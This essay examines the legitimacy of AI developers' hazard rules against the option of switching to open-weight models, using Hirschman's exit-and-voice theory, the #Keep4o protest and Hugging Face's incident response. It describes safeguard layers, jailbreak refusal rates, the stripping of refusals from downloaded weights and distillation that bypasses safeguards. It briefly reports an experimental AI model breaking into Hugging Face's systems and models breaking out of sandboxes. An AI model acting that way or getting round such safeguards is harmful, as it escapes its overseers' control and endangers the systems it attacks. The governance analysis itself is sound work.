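# Open-weight alternatives and the legitimacy of AI developers' hazard rules

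## Hazard rules, open-weight models and the missing mandate

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, restrict help with parts of biology, chemistry and computer security because it could let someone make a weapon or attack critical systems. The companies write these restrictions and enforce them wherever they sell their services, though no electorate or international body authorised them to do so. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish capable models that anyone can download and run. A person refused help by one model can often get it from another, which matters both for whether the restrictions are legitimate and for whether they prevent anything.

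A *hazard rule* is a developer's restriction on help with work that could contribute to mass harm. Developers enforce such rules through refusals, filters and limits on who gets access. The term does not cover refusals to write pornography or reproduce song lyrics, which are not meant to prevent harm on that scale. Developers set different thresholds for mass harm. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a looser standard, "catastrophic risk", and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

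### How a rule reaches a user

A hazard rule starts with a written threshold that describes what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry a biological threat through the full engineering cycle without a human. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Anthropic has two similar thresholds. The lower one concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who want a weapon of a known kind. The higher one concerns a well-funded team that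 could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Because OpenAI's High threshold uses 2021 as its baseline, a model can reach it even if it adds nothing to what people can already download.

The developer then trains the model to decline certain requests, but training follows the written policy only loosely. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, in October 2026, and according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* the company conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Users can also sometimes trick a model out of its restrictions, which is called a "jailbreak". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it still failed to refuse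 about one in twelve.

So the developers add classifiers, separate models that read what the user types and what the main model writes, and interrupt the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic (2026) explains how they work in a plan from October 2024, which is still on the page where it logs changes to its scaling policy. The output classifier updates its score as the model produces text, so it can interrupt an answer partway through. A slower set of classifiers examines conversations afterwards. A model that is cheap to run scans everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the company patches it and retrains the classifiers on it.

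Developers monitor accounts as well as messages. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it judges to be higher risk, so two people can ask the same question and get different treatment. Anthropic says it blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Developers can also reserve a model's least restricted version for customers whose identity or purpose they have checked, an arrangement called verified access.

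Anthropic's treatment of biology shows how the layers fit together. In November 2026 it released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Claude Opus 5, replies instead. Organisations that want the full model can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program.

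Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives the reasoning behind this. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It held the second judgement "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it applied the same expanded safeguards to a cheaper line of models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

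Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level, is the clearest case for cyber work. The label means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI combined trained refusals, classifiers and later detection. It reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It admitted that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it intended and might stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security. Some of Astra's monitors are instead meant to catch the model taking unauthorised actions. Those monitors control the model's conduct and are not hazard rules in the sense used here, although a user whose task halts may not be able to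 tell the difference.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

Nearly all of this machinery runs on computers the developer controls. Users can reach a *closed model* only through a service its developer controls. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters, or weights, that other people can download and run, and those people then control how they use it. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the common label "open source" is imprecise, because the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves.

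Most of the safeguard layers do not apply to a downloaded model. Classifiers that run alongside the model on a company's servers are either left out of the download or offered as an optional extra. The developer cannot monitor accounts or check users' identities. OpenAI can tighten a filter on Astra at any time, whereas a developer cannot change a copy of an open-weight model that is already on a private machine. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and users can remove them.

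Open-weight models can still be restricted, though. A developer may have trained its model to refuse some requests, and many people use a copy hosted by a company that can filter and monitor use much as OpenAI does. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. But OpenRouter is a marketplace for access to hosted models, so the figure doesn't show how many people run these models without supervision.

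Keeping a model closed doesn't fully contain its abilities either. Anthropic says that other parties train their own models on Claude's answers at industrial scale, a practice called distillation, and that this can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Help Net Security reports this claim and Anthropic's figure that its countermeasures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but both come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter.

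### The mandate problem

The *mandate problem* is that a developer sets rules for people worldwide without authorisation from them or from a body that represents them. Consultation alone does not count as authorisation. OpenAI takes feedback from academics, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government when it assesses risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) suggests that the process was much the same in November 2026. Anthropic has its own check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of its governance structure. According to Anthropic, the trust has been able since April 2026 to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These arrangements may well make the companies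 more careful, but they do not give a pharmacologist in Lagos, for example, any more say in the rules.

This is more than an ordinary business decision because it involves weighing costs and benefits for the whole world, which people usually expect public bodies to do. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and presents it as a way to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Yet it seems to partly agree that this judgement belongs with others, since it writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed the developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. OpenAI has made a similar concession about a different decision. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it wrote that whether to let AI systems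 improve themselves without human involvement should depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

Governments do play some part in hazard rules. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over safety concerns, and it lifted the limits on Fable only after Anthropic had added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. That cyber rule therefore has some public authority behind it, but the authority is American, and the rule also binds users who have no vote in American elections. Legislation provides another partial basis. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) ties its safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, but notes that these practices sometimes go beyond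 what the law requires. Where a hazard rule goes further than any law, the developer alone has to justify the extra part.

People who object to hazard rules often treat three complaints as one, though each needs a different remedy. Suppose a toxicologist asks Fable about her research and the older model answers instead. She might object that nobody authorised Anthropic to decide what toxicologists may ask, that she cannot contest the rule before anyone obliged to listen, or that the rule is mistaken because her work is harmless and the classifier cannot distinguish it from dangerous work.

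There is good evidence that the rules have often been mistaken in this sense. When Fable launched in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that by August the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Early testing of Fable 5.2 then showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than version 5.1, and Help Net Security adds that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If the company is right about that, the blocks it removed in November had hindered researchers without protecting anyone.

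A better classifier addresses the complaint about mistakes but not the other two. Anthropic decided both how strict to make the rule and how much to loosen it. People who fear an engineered virus had no more say in the 85% cut than virologists had in the original block. Verified access does not resolve this either, because applicants can request an exemption from the rule but cannot contest the rule itself. Exemptions are also uneven. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says that some providers grant special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

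Only the complaints about authorisation and contestation concern legitimacy, meaning the right to make the rule. That right is separate from whether the rule is good, since a parliament has the authority to pass a foolish law, while a stranger who correctly warns you about a poisoned well has no authority over you. Some theories of authority count good results towards the right to rule, so the separation is less clear than these examples suggest. It still matters in practice, because a developer could eliminate its false alarms and still govern people without their agreement.

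### Two questions about leaving

An obvious reply is that any business may turn customers away. Nobody expects a chemical supplier to have a public mandate before it declines a suspicious order. This reply has some force, but how much seems to depend on whether the customer can buy elsewhere. The refusal is an inconvenience if five other suppliers will serve her, but if no one else sells what she needs, the supplier is in effect deciding whether her work goes ahead.

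The economist Albert Hirschman used *exit* to mean leaving a provider rather than staying and complaining. For a user of AI models, exit means moving some or all of the work to a model without the same hazard rule. This already happens. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models. Rules meant to stop attackers led those models to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, Hall reports, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

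Does the option to leave for an open-weight model reduce the developers' need for a mandate? Does it also defeat the rules' purpose of preventing catastrophe?

Together they look like a dilemma. Suppose a closed model refuses a hundred requests, of which ninety-nine are harmless and one comes from somebody planning mass murder. If no other model is available, the rule stops the murderer, but it also stops ninety-nine people who never accepted the developer's authority. If an equally good model without the rule is easily available, the ninety-nine lose a minute each and have little to complain about, but the murderer also loses only a minute. The easier it is to switch models, the less the rule binds anyone and the less harm it seems to prevent.

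In his interview with Hall, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that restrictions on American developers will keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors once capable models are freely available. He also questions leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies. OpenAI predicts in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced cyber capability will soon spread beyond a handful of American laboratories. The example of the hundred requests assumes, however, that the harmless users and the dangerous one can switch to another model equally easily, and that it serves each of them equally well.

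## Exit, voice and loyalty, and what leaving does to complaints

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman tried to explain how organisations recover from decline. He assumed that any firm, party or state will slip from time to time, and that its managers find out in one of two ways. Some customers or members leave (*exit*), and the managers notice falling sales or membership. Others stay and complain (*voice*), which for Hirschman included everything from faint grumbling to violent protest. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, but Hirschman wanted to know how each affects the other.

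His answer matters for hazard rules because an open-weight model gives dissatisfied users somewhere to go. Their departure might push Anthropic or OpenAI to correct a badly drawn rule, but it might also remove the people who could have explained what was wrong with it.

### The customers who leave first

Hirschman traced the idea to a puzzle about the Nigerian railways in the 1960s. The trains ran so badly that they were losing business to lorries, even for peanuts travelling hundreds of miles from the north to the ports, where rail should have had the advantage. The railways didn't improve, although standard economics suggested that competition would force them to. Hirschman concluded that the lorries were part of the reason, because the shippers who suffered most from bad trains could switch, leaving few people with a large stake in the railways to "raise hell". The lost revenue didn't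 worry the managers either, because they expected the treasury to cover it.

The people who switch also tend to differ from those who stay. A price rise first drives away customers who were barely willing to buy, while a fall in quality often first drives away those who valued the product most, provided they can find something better. In Hirschman's example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools. Those parents would also have noticed exactly where the teaching had failed and kept complaining to the head about it. The head can learn very little about what to fix from falling enrolment alone.

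That effect depends on the alternative being better. If the only other school were cheaper and worse, the demanding parents would stay and complain. An open-weight model can be the better alternative for some users, even though it may well be weaker than Claude or ChatGPT overall. A virologist whose questions the closed model refuses cares mainly about getting an answer, and for those questions the open-weight model can be the better product.

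Hirschman also described the lazy monopoly, an organisation that benefits from a little competition because rivals take away its most troublesome customers. Latin American rulers did something similar when they encouraged their opponents to go into exile. AI developers compete hard for customers, so the label does not fit them in general, but it may fit how they treat researchers who work with dangerous pathogens. There are few such researchers, vetting them takes effort, and a mistake about one of them could be disastrous. A developer could be relieved to see them go, even if it had not planned for them to leave.

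*Loyalty*, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people stay longer than the quality of the product alone would justify, which gives their complaints time to work. It helps most when loyal members might still leave if nothing changes, because managers can safely ignore a member who would never leave.

### What East Germany changed

The 1970 theory is roughly that the easier it is to leave, the less people complain. This seemed about right for most of East Germany's history. Many potential critics left for West Germany, and the government expelled others, which weakened the opposition at home.

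In 1989, exit and voice rose together in East Germany. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans left through it in large numbers. People who wanted to stay protested, and in Leipzig some of them chanted that they were staying. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman accepted that exit had prompted voice in this case and that the two had then together brought down the regime.

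The visibility of the exits seems to explain much of the difference. A single family slipping over the border was a private matter, but when thousands left at once, everyone who remained could see that something was badly wrong. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model during its security investigation was somewhat visible in this way, since a well-known company had run into the rule and people heard about it. Nobody notices when a chemist downloads a model at home. If most exits from hazard rules are like the chemist's, the older view that more exit means less complaint is probably the better guide.

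### Whether a strict rule is a decline

Hirschman's basic case assumes that customers agree on what counts as a decline in quality. Nobody wants less punctual trains or worse teaching, even if some people mind more than others. Users of AI models disagree about whether looser hazard rules are a decline. When Anthropic loosened its biology filter, a microbiologist got a better product, but a user who fears an engineered virus may have thought it got worse.

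Hirschman's discussion of political parties comes closer. A party that moves towards the centre pleases some supporters and angers others. Hirschman argued that its more extreme voters, with nowhere else to go, have every reason to make trouble inside the party, and that they often get their way. He was replying to a common view that the party could ignore these voters because they had no alternative.

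Something similar could happen with hazard rules. Researchers who find a rule too strict can switch to another model. People who want a stricter rule gain nothing by switching, since a pathogen someone else makes could still reach them. If the researchers leave, a larger share of the remaining complaints will come from people who want the rule stricter, and the developer might tighten it in response. This is speculation, and the developer also faces commercial pressure to loosen the rule.

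Hirschman's theory fits one kind of complaint well. Suppose a classifier blocks harmless toxicology and protects nobody. The toxicologist and the person who fears toxins can both regard that as a defect, and Anthropic has said it wants fewer such errors. This is close to the kind of lapse Hirschman had in mind, which managers would fix if they knew about it. He said much less about problems like the mandate problem.

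### Leaving the firm, the rule or only the task

A toxicologist who is tired of refusals could cancel Claude and subscribe to ChatGPT. Anthropic would lose her fee, but OpenAI restricts biology too, so she might face much the same rule. Hirschman worried about markets like this, where rival firms share a defect and unhappy customers move from one to another. Each firm gains about as many customers as it loses, so none sees a reason to change, and the customers keep switching instead of complaining.

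She could also escape the rule while remaining an Anthropic customer, through verified access if she qualified. Or she could keep paying Anthropic for help with code and grant applications, and send only the blocked questions to an open-weight model. She would lose very little by this *partial exit*, and many users in her position would probably choose it.

When a user takes her toxicology questions to an open-weight model, the developer gets almost no signal. If she pays a flat monthly fee, Anthropic's income stays the same and its computing costs may even fall slightly. Its records show that she has stopped asking about toxins, but she might have changed projects, or she might have been a poisoner whom the refusals put off. The developer could easily read a drop in blocked requests as a success. A customer who pays by volume sends a somewhat stronger signal because her spending falls, though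 a few toxicology questions probably won't change the bill much.

Hirschman generally treated exit as the end of voice, since a former customer has little standing with the firm. A user who turns to an open-weight model only for a question Anthropic blocked is still a customer, so she keeps her standing. She could write to Anthropic and explain why the block was wrong, but she has less reason to make the effort because she already has her answer.

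### Fifty specialists

Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to a closed model, and 50 of them are specialists in fields that its hazard rule affects. In a year, the developer receives 500 informed complaints, which each identify a wrong refusal and explain why the work was harmless. The specialists make 400 of these, or eight each, and the other 950 subscribers make the remaining 100.

Suppose 40 of the specialists now leave for an open-weight model. The developer loses 4% of its users and, if everyone pays the same fee, 4% of its income. It also loses 320 of its 500 informed complaints, or 64%. If the 40 instead kept their subscriptions and moved only the refused tasks, complaints could fall by the same 64% with no loss of income.

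After the 40 leave, the number of informed complaints the developer receives each year would fall from one for every two users to fewer than one for every five. A manager who saw only that ratio might conclude that the classifier had improved.

How much the lost complaints matter depends on how much they overlapped. If all 50 specialists were reporting the same eight faults, the ten who remain will still report all eight. If each specialist had found eight faults that nobody else noticed, the developer will never hear about the 320 found by the 40 who left. The actual overlap is presumably somewhere in between, since two toxicologists will often run into the same block but a toxicologist and a malware analyst mostly won't.

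Even overlapping complaints can matter if the developer needs several before it acts. Suppose the 500 complaints are spread evenly over 50 faults, and an engineer investigates a fault only after five people have reported it. Each fault gets ten reports, so she investigates them all. If there are only 180 complaints, each fault gets three or four, and she investigates none.

A developer does not have to wait for complaints to find its filter's mistakes. It can hire virologists to test its classifier on ordinary research questions, and it can study the requests it has blocked. Anthropic has repeatedly reduced its blocking of biology requests, which shows that a developer can loosen a filter within months, though the size of the reductions does not show whether complaints, lost customers or internal testing prompted them. Hired testers will still miss some problems that working scientists run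 into, because they have to guess which questions those scientists would ask. A developer therefore has more to lose from specialists leaving if it relies heavily on users to find its mistakes.

### When the threat to leave works

An open-weight alternative can also make a developer listen to specialists, as long as they have not yet switched to it. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, the leaders of an organisation can prevent a damaging exit by choosing a different policy. Members who have built up voice then receive a share of the surplus, which is roughly the loss the two sides avoid by not parting. If nobody could leave, there would be no such surplus to share.

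Gehlbach uses "voice" to mean members' capacity to take part in setting policy. A feedback button doesn't give users voice in this sense, because a user who reports a wrong refusal may persuade the developer but has no part in the decision.

*Power and Politics* (2013), by the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, describes a simpler game between a citizen and a government, which can be adapted to a specialist and a developer. The developer introduces a rule that takes away something worth 1 to the specialist, and keeping the rule is worth 1 to the developer. The specialist can put up with the rule, leave at once, or complain, which reduces her payoff by *c*. If she complains, the developer either withdraws the rule or ignores her, in which case she can still leave. Leaving is worth *E* to her, and staying under the rule is worth 0. Keeping her as a customer is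 worth *L* to the developer.

The game is easiest to solve from the end. If *E* is below zero, the specialist will stay whatever happens, so the developer can ignore her and keep both the rule and her business. If *E* is above zero, she will leave if the developer ignores her. The developer then chooses between the rule, worth 1, and the customer, worth *L*, and drops the rule only if *L* is greater than 1. If it does, complaining gets her 1 − *c*. She will complain only if this is more than *E*, which she could get by leaving without complaining.

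Suppose complaining costs her 0.3 and the developer needs her custom enough to give way.

| Value of the alternative (*E*) | What the specialist does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (poor) | Puts up with the rule, since complaining would not help | Keeps the rule |
| 0.4 (fair) | Complains, because 0.7 is more than 0.4 | Withdraws the rule |
| 0.8 (excellent) | Leaves without complaining, because 0.8 is more than 0.7 | Keeps the rule |

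Better open-weight models may at first strengthen specialists' complaints and later silence them. The Nigerian railways failed for a different reason. Their managers did not much need the customers' money (in the game's terms, *L* was too low), so no alternative, however good, would have made them listen.

Partial exit weakens the threat to leave even when the alternative is only fair in quality. The original game doesn't include this move, but it is easy to add. If the specialist responds to being ignored by moving only her blocked questions, the developer keeps both her subscription and its rule, so it can ignore her as it would a customer with no alternative. To put pressure on the developer, she would have to threaten to move her other work too, which would hurt her more and make the threat harder to believe.

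A single subscriber rarely gains much leverage by threatening to leave. A pharmaceutical company that pays for thousands of accounts might, and so might a group of universities acting together. But the threat works equally well for a bad demand. A developer might loosen a justified restriction to keep a large client while ignoring a lone researcher whose complaint is correct.

### The #Keep4o protest

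OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in 2025 shows that some users protest when leaving is hard. On 7 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option. The dispute was about a retired model, not a hazard rule, and many of the protesters were grieving for a companion. The case is useful here mainly because two researchers have studied how people complained and how little they talked about going elsewhere.

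Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, published between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and labelled every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user who ran a creative business called the model's sudden loss a huge blow.

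Lai then used word lists to test whether people who wrote about losing a choice were also more likely to write about their rights. Rights language appeared in about 31% of posts that explicitly described losing a choice, against about 15% of the rest. Nearly all of the difference came from 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced", 16 of which also used rights language. Posts about grief and betrayal showed no clear link to rights language. In the abstract, Lai calls the removal of choice a "key catalyst" of the protest, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Sixteen posts are very few, and both measures come from the wording of the same post, so an angry writer could easily use both kinds of language. Lai accepts in the body of the paper that the figures show associations, not causes.

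Lai uses Hirschman's theory to explain the lack of talk about leaving, and argues that voice was the only option these users had left. ChatGPT was central to many users' work or study, so leaving was hard in practice. Some also believed that their companion could not exist anywhere else, and one wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". When another companion app, Soulmate, had shut down, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on a different service, but this made no sense to ChatGPT users who thought the companion and the model were the same thing.

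Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives or ways to make the transition. Yet among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement, even though other chatbots were available.

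Both studies searched for #Keep4o, so they would mostly miss people who had happily moved to another company's model and had little reason to keep posting the hashtag. The scarcity of posts about leaving is therefore weak evidence of how many users left. Wu's checks on the coding are also unfinished. They cover 200 posts with one human coder, and so far they test only the reasons people gave, so the 2.3% figure is unchecked.

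Some of the demands were more closely related to hazard rules. About a fifth of the posts that made a specific demand opposed changes to the model's behaviour, a category that includes safety mechanisms and automatic switching between models. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT had confirmed that the system could change models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. Fable similarly passes blocked biology questions to an older model, although OpenAI switched models to handle distress rather than to prevent mass harm. Another 976 posts asked for long-term preservation or independent use, including open weights, so some of those users were in effect using complaints to seek an exit.

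The outcome does not fit the game above well. If the protesters had nowhere to go, OpenAI should have ignored them, but it restored the model within days. Perhaps it believed that enough of them would cancel. In one post that Lai reproduces, the writer wonders whether it is time to get used to Gemini, Google's model. Or perhaps the bad publicity itself harmed the company, which the game leaves out. In January 2026, however, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement date, 13 February, but this time the company went ahead.

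Specialists who object to a hazard rule would probably find it harder to protest this way. Thousands of people could say they missed GPT-4o, and nobody needed technical knowledge to sympathise. A virologist who wants a biology filter loosened has to persuade people who cannot easily judge her work and may wonder why she wants the answers. She may also have to describe the blocked request to show that the refusal was mistaken, and in some cases she could not safely do that in public. These obstacles make complaining less attractive than quietly taking the question to another model.

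## Who can really switch to an open-weight model

Developers of open-weight models generally give the weights away, but not everyone whose question is blocked by another model can switch to one. A virologist, for example, needs a machine that can run the open-weight model, and even then it may refuse her question too.

She has a *real exit* only if all six of these conditions hold. She must know that the alternative exists, be able to afford it, be able to operate it, and be allowed to use it by both the law and her employer. The model must also be good enough for her task and less restrictive than her current one, at least on the question she wants answered.

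### How an exit can fail

Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, but how much this matters depends on the task. If the lag is nine months, a chemist whose question any good model could have answered two years ago loses nothing by switching, while a colleague who needs something the best closed model learned to do last month will have to wait about eight months. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, performed nearly as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models on several benchmarks. These results are encouraging for the average user, but a specialist needs the model to do well on her own problem. The lag could also grow for the most dangerous abilities. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if people consider models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos risky, China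 will not want them to be open either.

The cost depends on whether she runs the model herself or pays a company to host it. In the comments on Hugging Face's account of its security incident, one person worried that smaller organisations would be helpless without a server full of top-end graphics chips. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four Sparks, small desktop machines that Nvidia sells for AI work, and that this "does not cost a fortune". Neither gave a price, and a sum that is small for a company could still be more than a student can afford.

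Hosting is much cheaper for occasional use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure to find that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. Hosting also removes most of the need for technical skill, so it can help a toxicologist who owns a powerful workstation but has never installed a model. But she has to trust the hosting company with her questions.

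A blocked user may not know that she can switch to an open-weight model. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people recruited mainly through online technology forums in late 2025. In the main group of 237, about two thirds had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and about a quarter had used DeepSeek. Fewer than 13% had used Mistral, and fewer still had used Llama. Some of those who hadn't used these models had presumably heard of them, but the general public probably knows fewer alternatives than people who discuss AI on Reddit. A blocked user also needs to know which alternative would answer her, and the company that blocked her has little reason to tell her.

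Someone who could otherwise switch to an open-weight model may not have permission to use it. Suppose a hospital lets staff paste patient records into only one approved AI service, and that service blocks a doctor's question about a poisoning case. She could ask an open-weight model a general version of the question on her own laptop that evening, but she could not include the records, so the model would not be a usable substitute for her.

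Even if most people meet each condition, far fewer may meet all six. Suppose each condition holds for 80% of the people whom a hazard rule wrongly blocks. If the conditions were unrelated, only about 26% of those people could really switch (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If the same 20% failed every condition, 80% could. The true figure is probably in between, because money, skill and knowledge of the field tend to go together. This also means that those who can switch are mostly people who were already well equipped.

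### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face had all of these advantages when it investigated the break-in of July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI agents to analyze the full attack log of more than 17,000 events. The agents had to reconstruct the timeline, find out which passwords and access keys the attacker had reached, and separate real damage from activity meant to distract the investigators.

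The team first tried leading closed models through commercial services. To analyse the attack, it had to send those services large amounts of the attacker's commands and code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have expected to take days. It did not say how much time it had lost to the blocked requests.

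Running the model itself also let the company keep the working credentials in the logs on its own systems. If the team had used GLM-5.2 through an outside host, it might have avoided the refusals, but it would have had to send those credentials to that host during a security breach.

Hugging Face did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack when it published its account on 16 July. It noted that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, whichever model it was using, while the safeguards had delayed the defence. It advised other organisations to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed one. But it also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

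That position is consistent, because a filter can serve defenders badly and still stop some attackers, and one incident cannot show how many it stops. It was also fairly easy for Hugging Face to be forgiving, since it lost some time but still got the work done. It was able to switch models and complain at the same time, and nobody doubted its reasons for having the logs.

Imagine a computing student whose college website has been hacked. A lecturer asks her to go through the server's logs, but the closed model she uses on her phone blocks the request. She has no computer of her own and no money to spend. Her need is of the same kind as Hugging Face's and just as legitimate.

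| Condition | Hugging Face | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough for the task | GLM-5.2 completed the analysis | A model small enough for her phone would probably struggle with long logs |
| Affordable | It already had the machines | She can use only free services |
| Able to operate it | Its staff work with such models every day | She could learn, but has nothing suitable to practise on |
| Knows it exists | It hosts open-weight models for others | She may have heard of DeepSeek but not GLM |
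| Permission | It could decide how to handle its own data | The college may forbid her to upload passwords to an outside service |
| Less restrictive | GLM-5.2 accepted the logs | A free app may have its own filter |

The student's best alternative is probably a free app that runs an open-weight model on the developer's computers. This could work if the college allows it and the app accepts the logs, but she would have to give a company she knows little about the same kind of information that Hugging Face kept in-house. She could also read the logs by hand, which is realistic for 300 lines but not for 17,000. Verified access is unlikely to help her, since a developer can check a security firm much more easily than a student with a phone. Although the same rule applies to both, it restricts the student much more.

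### What people do after a refusal

These cases concern who could switch to an open-weight model, and there is much less evidence about who actually does. Most of that evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same question and choose the better one.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in which the user had asked a single question. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier to find refusals in the rest. The classifier labelled 88% of a held-out test set correctly. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds, which included safety and legality, won 8%, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals in which the model said it lacked the ability or the information won 16%. The gap between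 ethical refusals and ordinary answers remained after Pasch controlled for which models were competing and how long their answers were.

Most of these refusals had little to do with mass harm. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags material such as violence and illegal activity, did not flag 70% of the questions that drew an ethical refusal. Some of these questions asked for jokes or ways to cheat at video games. Users judged refusals more favorably when the tool had flagged the question, but even then refusals won only 11% of the time. Unsurprisingly, people dislike being refused something they have just asked for. The votes come only from the people asking, so they don't show what anyone else would have wanted the model to do.

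Voting in the arena is also much easier than changing provider, because the arena removes most of the obstacles to switching. The site has already found the second model, paid for it and put its answer on the screen. The user needs no skill or permission from an employer, and she can vote against a refusal without giving up the model that refused. So although the votes are decent evidence that refusals give people a reason to leave, they are a poor guide to how many will.

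Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used arena data to estimate how this preference could affect competition. In their model, users consider the chance of a refusal when deciding whether to ask something risky, and they also choose which answer they like best. Closed models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for the risky questions. The estimates suggested that closed models could gain even more of the market if every developer had to follow the same moderation policy.

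This supports the idea that a hazard rule can create demand for an open-weight model that would otherwise lose. But the modeled market shares are based on choices between answers, which don't require anyone to cancel a subscription or set up a server. In real use, the weaker models would also have to be attractive enough to make up for that trouble.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to observing what people do. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one question and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared users who happened to get a refusal with users who happened to get an answer, and checked whether they sent another message. The data covered 15 models in two large public collections of conversations. Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, making 19 cases, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate.

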